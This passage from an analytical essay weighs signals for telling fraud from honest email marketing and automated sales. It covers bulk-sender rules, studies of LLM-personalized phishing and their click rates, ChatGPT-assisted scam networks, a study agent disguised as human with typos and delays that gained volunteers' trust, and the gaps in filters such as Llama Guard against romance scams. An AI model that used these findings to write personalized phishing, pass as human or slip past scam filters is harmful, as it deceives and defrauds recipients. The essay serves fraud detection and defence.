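| Gmail | About 5,000 messages in 24 hours to personal accounts, per primary domain | Authentication, one-click unsubscribe for marketing, few complaints |
| Microsoft | 5,000 messages a day to consumer accounts, per "From" domain | Authentication |
| Yahoo | "Significant volume" | Authentication, one-click unsubscribe for marketing, few complaints |

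None of the three companies treats bulk senders as suspected fraudsters. Most large banks, airlines and retailers must have passed 5,000 messages a day long ago. The companies penalize bulk senders for failing to meet their requirements. Google may reject mail that fails authentication or put it in the spam folder, but a sender whose marketing lacks one-click unsubscribe only loses access to help with delivery problems. Microsoft rejects mail with a notice that the domain "does not meet the required authentication level". It sends this notice because of faulty technical records, so a charity might receive it and a fraudster with correct records would not.

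*Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026) gives an invented example of an honest sender whose mail is rejected. A retailer changes its email platform in October and sends a Black Friday announcement to 200,000 subscribers. The new platform signs the messages with its own domain instead of the retailer's, so Gmail and Outlook reject many of them. The requirements have changed little since 2024, but the penalties have become harsher. Microsoft's rules took effect in May 2025, and Google began to step up enforcement that November.

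Google's 5,000-message threshold may matter less than it seems to. *Are you a grown-up sender?* (2024), by the email delivery specialists Word to the Wise, suggests that Google named a figure only to avoid arguments about what "bulk" means, and that in practice it recognizes bulk senders much as Yahoo does. This is an informed guess about Google's private systems, but if it is right, a marketer gains little by stopping at 4,900 messages.

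The published limit would also miss most cold outreach, honest or not, if it were used as a test for fraud. Apollo.io treats forty emails a day as a cautious rate. At that rate, a sender would need 125 domains to reach 5,000 emails a day, and each domain would be far below the limit. Google's sender rules also don't cover mail to Google Workspace accounts, which companies use, so sales emails to those accounts don't count toward the limit.

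### Honest senders with sudden peaks

A limit based on a sender's own history can flag much smaller senders, but it can also flag honest businesses whose mail is seasonal. A florist might email 2,000 regular customers most weeks and all 60,000 past customers in the week before Mother's Day, a thirtyfold increase. A thief who took over the florist's account and sent 60,000 phishing emails would cause the same increase.

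Yahoo warns senders that a sudden spike in volume can get them "flagged as a compromised sender and marked as spam", and advises them to spread a campaign over time. Twilio, which runs an email-sending service, reports that Yahoo delays mail more often than other providers do, especially mail that departs from an established pattern. Blueshift's *Yahoo sender guidelines* reproduce a Yahoo notice that cites "unexpected volume or user complaints", which doesn't tell the sender whether they sent too much at once or recipients disliked the mail.

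Comparing sending volume this Mother's Day with last year's would clear an established florist of suspicion, but not a florist in its first year or any business with a real emergency. A manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault in a heater has to write to every buyer immediately, and may have sent them nothing since the receipt. Yahoo lets senders give notice of "a large launch or a legal notification" and may adjust their reputation in its systems, but it doesn't promise that the mail will reach the inbox.

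Google also asks senders to increase their volume gradually. A florist or a swindler can plan for that, but a manufacturer with urgent news can't. A rule against sudden growth therefore catches some honest senders along with careless criminals and hijacked accounts, and it misses criminals who increase their volume slowly.

### Fraud that is small or spread out

Some frauds involve few messages. Business email compromise can succeed with one email to one person. If the victim wires, say, $50,000, a modest sum for a company, the criminal makes about 18 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign would have earned from 348 million emails. Criminals who can earn that much from one victim have little reason to send in bulk. One Cambodian operation had only hundreds of targets.

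Lowering the limit to catch such cases would not work. A rule that flagged anyone who sent ten similar emails would flag recruiters, landlords and parents organizing a school trip, but still miss the email to the finance director.

Other frauds are large but spread over many accounts. Storm's operators distributed work orders across the botnet, each typically containing about 1,000 addresses. In three weeks, they sent one campaign, meant to infect more computers, to an estimated 400 million addresses, according to Kreibich and colleagues. The volume would have been obvious to anyone who could see the whole botnet, but the operator of each mail server could see only the messages that server received.

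Mail operators partly solved this problem by sharing what they saw. In 2008 some of them used a common blacklist of computers that had written to spamtraps, which are addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. Kanich and colleagues checked Storm's machines against the list for almost two weeks. Fewer than a quarter of the machines that never appeared on it had reported delivering any spam. Spamtraps can expose even a machine that sends little mail, because nobody has given the sender the address. They work less well against a criminal who picks each target from a professional networking site, since a trap address is unlikely to be linked to a profile with a job and a career history.

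Campaigns today often send from ordinary accounts or newly registered domains, where Storm used infected machines. To measure such a campaign, a provider first has to work out which senders belong together. Google's rule about subdomains handles the easiest case, where the domain name shows the common owner. When the names are unrelated, a provider could look for matching text, but a campaign that changes both its senders and its wording evades both per-sender counts and text fingerprints. The provider then needs some other connection, such as a shared payment card or links that lead to the same server.

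Linking a campaign's accounts shows the provider its full size and lets the provider act against all of it at once. It doesn't establish fraud, since honest sellers rotate domains too. If Tallybrook and Countwell each sent forty emails a day from each of 125 domains, a provider that linked the accounts perfectly would count 5,000 emails a day for each company.

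## Personalization as a signal

If Countwell has a language model write a separate email to every shop owner, text fingerprints will probably miss the campaign, but the emails will still all mention facts about their recipients. The older advice is to distrust a message that could have gone to anyone and trust a sender who knows your name and business, while the newer advice is to distrust a stranger who knows a lot about you.

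Neither rule can tell the two accounting offers apart. Martin's email mentions his new repair workshop and Dana's mentions her second shop, so the older rule clears both and the newer one flags both. The pair was chosen to be hard, though, so either rule might still work on most mail.

### Four levels of personalization

| Level | What differs between recipients | Data the sender needs | Example |
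|---|---|---|---|
| Name merge | A name in an otherwise fixed text | A contact list | "Hi Dana" |
| Segment | Which of several texts a group gets | A few facts for sorting the list, such as trade, city or past spending | One text for bakeries, another for bicycle shops |
| Behavior-based | The products, the offer or the timing | A record of what each person searched for, bought or nearly bought | A reminder about an abandoned shopping cart |
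| Individually written | The whole text | Facts about that person, and time to write | An email about Dana's second shop |

Dotdigital, which sells email marketing software, describes grouping customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It found that most companies relied instead on emails that respond to behavior, such as leaving a cart without paying. These emails need records that a stranger doesn't normally have. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) explains that Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace, uses its customers' search histories and its own recommendation system to choose what to show each of them.

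An individually written email looks more personal than a cart reminder, but the facts in it may be less private. For example, anyone could read about Dana's second shop in a local newspaper. Until recently, the main expense in producing such an email was the writer's time.

### The old suspicion of generic mail

The older advice is based on the time it takes to research a recipient. Someone who sends ten million emails can't look up every recipient, so if an email shows ten minutes of research, the sender probably had a particular reason to write to that person.

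*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* examined 6,000 phishing emails that people had reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group since September 2023 and classed 3,937 of them as spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at particular people. Only 8.6% of those contained personal details such as a name, a specific interest or a recent activity, compared with 28% of legitimate emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

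A mailbox with 1,000 emails of each kind, in those proportions, would contain 366 personalized emails, of which 86, or a little under a quarter, would be phishing. Of the generic emails, 56% would be phishing, barely more than the 50% for the whole mailbox. For this mail, then, personal detail was fairly good evidence that an email was honest, but its absence was very weak evidence of fraud.

This test overstates how well the rule works, because much of Enron's mail went between colleagues, who had good reason to use names. The phishing sample also contains only emails that somebody recognized and reported. If personal detail makes people less likely to report an email, as the survey answers in *Engineered Persuasion* suggest, the true share of personalized phishing is higher than 8.6%.

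The result also reverses when language models write the phishing. The same researchers used language models to generate phishing emails, and about 85% of them were personalized. If those emails replaced the reported phishing in the imaginary mailbox, three quarters of the personalized emails would be phishing. But the researchers set out to produce personalized emails, so their figure shows what criminals could send rather than what they usually send.

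Honest businesses also send generic mail because it works. Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* describes a two-week trial that the online retailer Wine Access ran with about 27,500 customers. Customers who received its daily newsletter, whether drafted by staff or by a model, bought about twice as often as those who received none. A filter that treated generic mail as suspicious would have blocked these newsletters, even though customers were buying from them.

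### What personal detail does to click rates

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports the largest experiment on personalized phishing. The researchers sent emails to 7,741 employees at a partner university as part of the staff's regular phishing training. Anyone who clicked the link reached a page of safety advice.

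Web searches had found public information on 4,010 of these people. Language models used it to write individual emails to 3,310 of them. A senior security researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, using the same kind of information. The remaining 600, and all the employees without public information, got one of two generic emails.

Among recipients of the generic emails, 3.9% clicked, compared with 10.0% for the model's individual emails and 24.2% for the handwritten ones. Only 99 people received handwritten emails, and 24 of them clicked, so the true rate could easily be 17% or 32%. Still, both kinds of personalized email clearly did better than the generic ones.

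Comparing 3.9% with 10.0% exaggerates the effect of personalization, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may differ from their colleagues in other ways. A better comparison is with the 600 employees who had public information but got a generic email. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across six small groups, averaging about 6%. By that measure, the click rate for the model's personalized emails was less than twice the rate for generic ones, rather than about 2.6 times.

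The university required the researchers to warn staff a week before the first email, which probably reduced clicking. The researchers also exempted their own emails from the spam filter, so the figures show how people respond to phishing that reaches them, but not how much of it the filter would have blocked.

Among recipients of model-written emails, those with the least public information about them clicked 12.7% of the time, while those with the most clicked 6.3% of the time, hardly more than similar colleagues who got generic mail. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it and stray from the concrete facts. People with a large public profile may also be more used to hearing from strangers.

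Each model-written email cost about $0.03 and took 45 seconds of computing. The human-written ones took seven minutes each, which at a wage of $30 an hour is $3.50 per email, more than a hundred times as much. The team ran small models on its own hardware, and today's models would probably write better emails.

In a smaller experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent simulated phishing messages to 101 volunteers and found much higher rates (*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, 2026).

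| | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 7,741 university employees | 101 volunteers, recruited around universities |
| What they expected | A phishing exercise at some point | "Targeted marketing emails" |
| Clicks on generic phishing | 3.9% | 12% |
| Clicks on model-written personal emails | 10.0% | 54% |
| Clicks on personal emails by human experts | 24.2% | 54% |

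Recipients' expectations probably explain much of the difference. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails, in return for a $5 gift card or donation, and nobody had mentioned phishing to them. The university employees had instructions to delete anything suspicious. Even generic phishing was three times as successful with the volunteers as with the employees.

The volunteers had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made it easier to find the right person online. The software's profiles were accurate in 88% of cases. Heiding and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were stronger than the models in the university experiment. This may be why their software did as well as human experts, while Czybik and colleagues' software did less than half as well. But with 101 people in four groups, 54% is only 13 or 14 clicks, so the exact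 rate is very uncertain.

The volunteers in this experiment expected targeted marketing but received targeted phishing, and about half of those who got a personalized email clicked. Neither experiment included honest sales emails, however, so the click rates show why a criminal would want to personalize, but not how much more likely a personalized email is to be fraudulent.

### Strangers who know a lot

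The newer advice assumes that personal detail from an unknown sender makes people wonder where the sender got it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* tested this by asking 70 people to rate how suspicious screenshots of emails seemed, from 1 to 5. Half saw model-written phishing, half saw real phishing, and everyone also saw legitimate emails.

Participants rated model-written phishing slightly less suspicious than legitimate emails, with average scores of 2.75 and about 3. Real phishing averaged 4.44. Among the 35 model-written emails, the more personalized ones tended to seem less suspicious. The correlation was −0.49, where −1 would mean that the rankings by personalization and by suspicion were exactly opposite.

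This counts against the newer advice, but not heavily. The emails differed in more than personalization. The most suspicious ones were mostly threats, romantic approaches and offers of a favor in return for information, which might worry people however personalized the emails were. The participants were also reading emails addressed to somebody else, so a mention of a music festival couldn't make them uneasy that a stranger knew about their own trip to it.

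*Engineered Persuasion* comes closer, because its 180 participants were working adults who read emails about their own jobs. Each rated eight model-written phishing emails, two at each of four levels of detail, and said what they would do with them.

| Details available to the model | Would open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
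| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 43.0% |

Ratings of how convincing the emails were also rose, from 57 to 64 out of 100. Among people who wouldn't open the link, the share who would report the email as phishing fell from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest, while the share who would delete it rose. This matters to mailbox providers because they learn about fraud partly from reports.

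Most of the rise may come from the coworker's name. At the highest level, the sender mentioned the coworker in 300 emails, and participants would have opened the link in 47.3% of them. Subtracting these from the total gives a rate of about 21% for the other 58 emails at that level. The model chose which emails mentioned the coworker, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and 58 is a small number. Still, the difference suggests that people are more likely to open a link when a detail gives them a reason to trust the sender than when it only shows knowledge about them.

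These participants had no reason to wonder how the sender knew so much, because they had typed the details into the survey themselves. They also knew that every email was phishing. The university experiment is a better test of how people react to a stranger's knowledge, because its emails came from strangers who had looked the recipients up, and the recipients clicked more often. Most people don't seem to be put off when a stranger knows facts about their work, at least if those facts are already public.

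Mistakes in personal details put people off. One participant in *Engineered Persuasion* received an email about lesson plans and objected, "I don't do lesson plans". About a third of the comments on personal details were negative, typically because the details were wrong or vague. Model-written phishing may contain many such mistakes. The emails in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* each mentioned between 17 and 50 people, places and other named things, but only one or two of these came from the target's posts, and the model made up most of the rest.

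A wrong detail in a message is a useful warning to the recipient, who is often the only one able to spot it. But it mainly shows that the sender doesn't know the recipient, which is also true of honest cold sellers with out-of-date contact lists.

People may be wrong not to suspect a stranger who knows a lot about them. The advice to be suspicious could still be good if most strangers who write in such detail were criminals. Testing this would require counting how many honest sales emails, recruiters' messages and charity appeals contain the same kind of detail, which none of these studies did. A great many probably do, since many sales teams use models to research prospects and draft emails.

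### Why honest marketers personalize

Honest businesses have the same incentive to personalize as criminals, though they seem to gain less from it. Jobson and colleagues tested email subject lines on more than a million Mercari users who had stopped opening the app. Half got a fixed sentence naming one recommended item, and the other half got a subject line that a model wrote around several recommended items. The second group clicked on items in the email 24% more often, but they opened only slightly more emails, a difference that could be due to chance, and were no more likely overall to buy anything.

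Both groups' subject lines were personalized, so the experiment shows the value of a better-written personal message, not of personalization itself. The model cost only about $300 a week, well under a tenth of a cent per recipient. Mercari put its main effort into checking. Staff read 1,000 sample subject lines, the company then ran seven kinds of internal review, and every email carried a note that AI had written its subject line. Recipients see none of this work except the note, which a swindler could copy.

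MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, describes a field experiment in which an Indian retailer sent its customers advertisements over WhatsApp. Videos in which an AI-generated presenter spoke a customized script got 6.5% more clicks than a generic video and 9.4% more than a personalized picture. The generic video therefore did slightly better than the personalized picture, so the format mattered about as much as the personal content.

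*Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) found larger gains in three experiments with a video game company and over a million of its users. Users opened AI-revised emails up to 22% more often, and revision and personalization both improved short-term results. The effects on customer retention were mixed.

Personal detail may help these companies less than it helps a phisher because their customers already know who is writing. A cold seller, whom recipients don't know, might gain about as much as a phisher, but these experiments didn't test that because they all involved existing customers.

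Consumers' survey answers also give marketers a reason to personalize. Adobe Express' *Why a “human touch” still matters in AI-written emails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 Americans, of whom 37% said that generic messages made marketing emails less appealing, while 78% objected to pushy ones. In the same survey, 18% said they had unsubscribed from a sender because they suspected that AI had written the email. Adobe sells design tools to marketers, and people may not accurately report why they unsubscribed, but the answers help explain why honest senders, like scammers, try to hide their use of AI.

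### What effort shows about the sender

Economists call something a costly signal if it is informative because not everyone would spend the money or effort to send it. Galdin and Silbert (2025) study what happens to job applications when language models let applicants tailor their text with almost no effort, in *Making Talk Cheap*. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) measured the change on Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short jobs. In April 2023, the site gave members on certain plans a button that wrote a cover letter to fit the job description.

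Before the button appeared, applicants whose letters closely matched the job description were more likely to hear back from the employer. Afterward, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 52%. Only about 17% of the letters came from the tool, but employers couldn't tell which ones, so the correlation fell for the other letters too, and applicants who tailored their own got less credit for the effort. Applicants could also use GPT-4, released a month earlier, so the button may not be the only cause.

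Employers gave more weight to applicants' past work on the site. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favor established workers over newcomers. If recipients of sales emails react the same way, a careful email will do less for an honest new company, which has no more of a track record than a new fraud.

While a cover letter is supposed to show ability or interest, personal details in an email showed only that the sender expected the effort to be worthwhile, not that the sender was honest. This was true even when adding them took a lot of work. Romance-baiting crews spend weeks on a target, and a criminal planning a business email compromise can justify an afternoon of research on the finance director. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by Barracuda that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. Barracuda must define spear phishing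 far more narrowly than the researchers who classified two thirds of their sample that way. If the estimate is even roughly right, the most carefully personalized phishing was already the most dangerous long before language models made it easy to produce.

The kind of fact in a message can be more informative than the number of facts. An email that correctly lists what Dana ordered last Tuesday comes from a business with her order records or from someone who obtained them improperly. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* describes stolen data as expensive and hard to get compared with public posts, so accurate private records are some evidence of a real customer relationship. Countwell would struggle to provide such records, but Tallybrook couldn't provide them either, because Dana isn't its customer yet.

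## Automated conversation as a signal

Suppose Dana and Martin both reply to ask how the free trial works. "Owen Pryce" and "Helen Marsh", both of them software, answer within a minute. The two shop owners now have more than a single email to judge, and so does any provider that can see the exchange.

Automated replies are weak evidence of fraud. Plenty of honest help desks use software to answer customers, while most of the staff in the Myanmar scam division that Gressel and colleagues mapped were people working from scripts. Timing doesn't help much either. A rule against machine-like replies would flag honest help desks whose software answers instantly at any hour because customers like that. It would miss the agent that the same researchers built for an experiment described below, which waited before replying, split its texts into short bursts, added small typos and went offline at night.

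### What each kind of agent does

| Step | Customer-service agent | AI sales agent | Scam chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Answers a question about an order or bill | Writes about the recipient's business, or answers an inquiry | Answers people who click an ad, or sends a "wrong number" text |
| Building trust | Shows that it has the customer's record | Names other customers, offers a free trial | Flatters, shares an invented life story, shows other people's winnings |
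| Answering doubts | Cites the company's policy, or fetches a colleague | Sends references, offers a discount until Friday | Sends forged documents, allows a small withdrawal |
| Asking | Proof of identity, sometimes a payment | A meeting, then a subscription | A deposit, then more payments to get it back |

The first three steps differ mostly in whether the statements are true, which the conversation alone often can't show. A customer-service agent may at first seem the most suspicious of the three, because it asks for account details almost immediately. The last step differs most clearly. Tallybrook charges for a product, and Dana can stop paying when she stops using it. A scammer's demands tend to grow, and each new payment is supposed to keep the earlier ones from being lost.

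### Two scam networks that used ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The operators bought social media ads for "Klub Romantis" aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code.

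On Telegram, the man received some replies from people using ChatGPT and others that were automated. The operators invited him to join a dating platform, where a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulated fictitious clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last, such as buying a "VIP card" or paying a hotel deposit. Finally the operators invented a large fee, which they called the "kill". Once he had sent all he could, they blocked him.

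OpenAI likened this workflow to a cold-outreach sales program. The operation had a "Lead Generation" department, and its daily reports estimated how much money each target would yield, as a sales forecast does. The chatbot played a small part, and its exchanges would have looked like advertising for an escort service, which many platforms forbid but isn't necessarily fraud. The mentor's messages and the invented fees were much better evidence of fraud.

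The Cambodian network that OpenAI reported in July 2026 ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. It used ChatGPT to write and translate conversations on WhatsApp and Telegram. To appeal to targets' emotions, the operators used romantic language, offers of "risk-free" investments or bonuses that were about to expire. They backed up their stories with forged passports, legal notices and stock-purchase confirmations before asking for a deposit, fee or fine.

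Neither network was large compared with legitimate marketing. The dating agency may have been talking to hundreds of men at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. The July network may have dealt with hundreds of targets in all, some of whom lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI drew these figures from the scammers' own messages and couldn't verify them. A limit on the number of automated conversations would have stopped Salesforce's AI agents, with their 130,000 sales leads, long before it stopped either network.

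OpenAI could see the demands for money because the scammers used ChatGPT to write or translate them. If the scammers had used it only for the friendly opening, the company would have had far less evidence of fraud.

### Why an absurd story could save labor

Some scams are recognizable from the first message. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why so many scammers told a story that most people had learned to laugh at. Of the scam emails cataloged on one website, 51% placed the money in Nigeria and another 34% placed it elsewhere in West Africa, though the scammers could just as easily have named Portugal or Switzerland.

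Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the absurdity saves labor. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes up the attacker's time. If someone corresponds for a week and then becomes suspicious, that time is wasted. Herley calls such people false positives, because the attacker wrongly identified them as victims. A ridiculous story makes most of them ignore the email, and the few people who still answer are unusually likely to pay.

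The argument has a simple mathematical core. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of corresponding with someone who never pays. Corresponding with everyone is profitable only if *dG* is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*, or equivalently if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

For example, if one person in 100 would pay, the gain from that person has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation.

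Now suppose a scammer can send either a plausible or an absurd email to the same list, and each victim pays $2,000. These numbers are invented:

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who pay | 60 | 30 |
| Money received | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Result at $20 per conversation | $80,000 loss | $50,000 profit |
| Result at $0.10 per conversation | $119,000 profit | $59,950 profit |

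At $20 per conversation, the scammer earns more from the absurd email, even though it loses half the victims. At ten cents, the plausible email earns about twice as much as the absurd one. The two emails earn the same at about $6.30 per conversation. The formula still holds when replies become cheap, but the absurd email is no longer the better choice. Herley noted that there is little point in restraint if an attack costs nothing.

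The cost of conversation hasn't fallen to zero for every scammer. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 into 2025 reported daily use of ChatGPT, but insiders also said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. Model prices have fallen since. A more lasting limit is the time of the senior staff who take the money, since the crews don't trust juniors or software with that stage. A plausible email also attracts more skeptical people, who can report the scammer's account.

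Scammers therefore still have a reason to screen people, but they can do it later. Software can talk to everyone who replies, and a person can take over once a target has shown that they have money and trust the scammer. The fake dating agency worked roughly this way, with a chatbot talking to people first and a "mentor" coming in later.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley counted the emails people sent, not the ones that succeeded. Perhaps unskilled newcomers copying an old format sent most of the absurd emails, while a few better-written ones made most of the money. The objection is serious, and Herley had no data on success rates to answer it. But language models should make absurd openings rarer under either explanation, because they reduce the effort experienced crews spend on conversations and make it easier for beginners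 to write well.

Some scammers still make absurd offers. OpenAI's February report reproduces a 2025 text message that promised implausibly high pay for little work. Such an offer is still good evidence of fraud, but a sensible opening message is becoming a less reliable sign that the sender is honest.

Automated replies also weaken one of Herley's proposed defenses, which was to have people pose as promising victims to waste scammers' time. Someone who occupies a chatbot for a week takes almost none of the scammer's time, and would have to reach the senior staff to do the scammer much harm.

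### A week of conversation with a hidden machine

Software that holds conversations cheaply is of little use to a scammer if nobody trusts it. To test that trust, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was the disguised agent, which ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed an agenda based on scam playbooks but kept the conversations platonic.

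Thirty-two people began the main study and 22 finished. They gave the software significantly higher scores than the human partner for overall trust (p = 0.007) and typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, the software and the human partner each asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. The software persuaded 46% of them (10 people) and the human partner 18% (4 people).

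The difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent recommended a productivity app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were also university staff doing this as part of their job, whereas real scammers have months of practice. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money. But the experiment shows that an older model could keep up a friendly, human-seeming relationship for a week. Several volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them accepted the agent's excuses.

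Volunteers described the software as attentive, positive and a good listener. An honest company would want its customer-service agent to earn the same praise, so warmth is poor evidence of fraud.

The researchers also tested three message filters that companies offer to developers. They had a model write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran every message through the filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams and 75.6% of e-commerce scams, but only 2% of the romance conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance conversations, always for the wrong reason, such as classing a compliment about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

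None of the three filters identified any of the romance scams. The conversations covered only the first contact and the trust-building, before anyone had tried to take money, and two of the filters are designed to detect abusive language, not fraud. A filter that flagged these conversations from single messages would probably also flag many ordinary friendships.

### What a whole conversation can reveal

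A detector that keeps track of earlier messages does much better. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare built one that updates a summary of the conversation every few messages (*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, 2026). It records who the other person claims to be, whether that changes, and whether they ask for money, secrecy or a move to another app.

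The team tested it on 128 scam conversations, 110 of them real, and 150 honest ones.

| What the detector could use | Scams found | Honest conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 25.0% | 0.7% |
| The last six messages | 60.9% | 0% |
| The full system, with a running summary | 98.4% | 2.7% |

Most of the 150 honest conversations came from general collections of dialogue, which makes them an easy comparison. The team therefore wrote 76 harder ones that began like scams but turned out to be innocent. The system flagged five of these, or 6.6%. Two were among the ten wrong-number conversations, and the other three involved a family emergency, a discussion of finance or cryptocurrency, and a gift card. It flagged none of the conversations with recruiters, banks, marketplace buyers or customer-support agents.

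That is encouraging for honest businesses, but there were only about ten conversations of each kind. A detector that wrongly flags a fifth of all recruiters would still pass ten in a row about one time in ten. The test also had no category for cold sales, the most likely confound.

Adnan and colleagues also ran the system on 83 real romance scams, with a median length of 469 messages. It caught all of them, typically by the sixth message. The collection contains no honest conversations, though, so a detector that flagged every friendly stranger by the sixth message would have scored the same.

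None of these tests measured how often each feature appears in honest sales, so the table below is a judgment based on the cases above and on ordinary sales practice.

| Feature | Scam | Honest sale | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A bonus is about to expire | A discount ends on Friday | Weak |
| Persistence | Daily messages for weeks | Reminders and calls | Weak |
| Questions about money | Savings and investments | Budget | Weak |
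| Change of channel | To a private messaging app | To a phone or video call | Weak to moderate |
| Invented identity | A nonexistent trader or lawyer | Software with a human name | Strong if someone can check it |
| Secrecy | The target must tell nobody | Confidentiality terms between companies | Strong when it keeps the target from getting advice |
| Guaranteed returns | High profit with no risk | A modest fixed rate on a deposit | Strong when the return is high |
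| Fee to release money | The target must pay to get a prize or their own funds | Very rare | Strong |

Another network in OpenAI's February report combined several of the strong features. It posed as at least six law firms that recovered money for victims of earlier scams. The operators promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all of a victim's money, then demanded a 15% "service fee" before handing any over. They also generated fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. A detector that checked only the request for 15% might classify it as an ordinary legal bill, but one that also checked earlier messages could flag the contradiction with the promise.

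General persuasion techniques are less useful. In *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026) analyzed 102,054 reports from BBB Scam Tracker, a website where the public can report scams. They looked for nine techniques, including authority, urgency, liking and social proof (showing that other people have already agreed). About three quarters of the reports contained at least two. Among reports with usable loss figures, each additional technique was associated with a 26% higher expected loss.

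A good salesperson also uses several of these techniques. Tallybrook might use three by mentioning its four hundred customers, being friendly to Dana and offering a discount until Friday. Ma and colleagues had no honest conversations to compare with the scams, so their figures help to rank scams by severity but don't distinguish scams from honest sales.

Even the strong features would miss Countwell. Helen Marsh only needs Martin to follow one link and type his bank password, so she doesn't need secrecy, guaranteed profits or a release fee. She can answer every question about invoices correctly until he types it.

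### Error rates on live phone calls

A warning about a phone scam has to arrive during the call, so it must be based on only part of the conversation. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five language models could detect scams from transcripts of Chinese calls after each speaker's turn. On synthetic calls, the models detected nearly every scam, but for four of the five, 23% to 30% of warnings were about honest calls (a precision of 70% to 77%).

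In one of these calls, an airline's agent was helping a customer change a flight. The detector labeled the call fraudulent when the agent mentioned the "payment" for the change. Models that read whole transcripts after the call made far fewer such mistakes, with a precision of at least 95%. Letting the live detector answer "uncertain" raised one model's precision from 70% to 85%, but that model then missed 6% of the scams, up from none.

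The synthetic calls were unusually hard to classify because their creators deliberately put suspicious words into honest conversations. Precision was 94% or higher on transcripts of real calls from public video sites, but these real calls may be unusually easy because people tend to post striking examples.

*Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* (2026), a benchmark for voice phishing, found that open language models of all sizes were poor at recognizing the structure of a dialogue. This is another reason for caution, because the same request can be normal at one point in a call and alarming at another.

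*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores the risk of a scam from the sound of a call, without a transcript. It gives a first score after ten seconds and updates it every two seconds. Given a random scam call and a random honest one, it would rank the scam as riskier about 99.5% of the time. But that figure comes from scoring complete calls, and synthetic voices read all of the dialogues. The team also didn't train the system specifically to be right early.

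Phone companies have published some results from real customers, though the figures are hard to interpret.

| Service | Published result |
|---|---|
| KT, South Korea, early 2025 | 90.3% accuracy among 1,528 cases it could verify |
| KT, first half of 2025 | 91.6% accuracy; 14.6 million calls analyzed |
| LG Uplus, South Korea | 95% accuracy; about 5,500 detections a month |
| Google Scam Detection | No error rate in its announcements |

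The first figure comes from Commsrisk, a website about risks in the phone industry, and the second from Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection*. The LG Uplus figures come from *Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association.

"Accuracy" here probably describes only the cases that KT could check afterward. It can't mean the share of all calls that the software judged correctly, because KT would then have made about 1.2 million mistakes in six months. If the checked cases were all warnings, about 148 of the first 1,528 were false. None of these figures gives the share of honest calls that set off a warning, which an honest business would most want to know.

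KT did disclose that the false alarms included normal calls about billing and payment collection, according to Asia Business Daily. Edaily reports that KT also gave a false-positive rate of 0.003% for a separate spam-blocking service over six days in 2026, but that rate can't be used as the missing figure because it measures a different service.

Google reduces false alarms by not examining some conversations. According to *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, the software skips conversations with people in the user's contacts, and it is on by default for text messages but off for calls. The contacts exemption covers friends and existing suppliers, but not a new supplier, a recruiter or Tallybrook. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* acknowledges that romance baiting lacks the typical warning signs and that catching it takes more capable models.

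### Laws on bots that pass for people

Owen Pryce is software with a human name, and its messages to Dana don't disclose that it is software. Several laws deal with this kind of concealment, whether or not anyone loses money.

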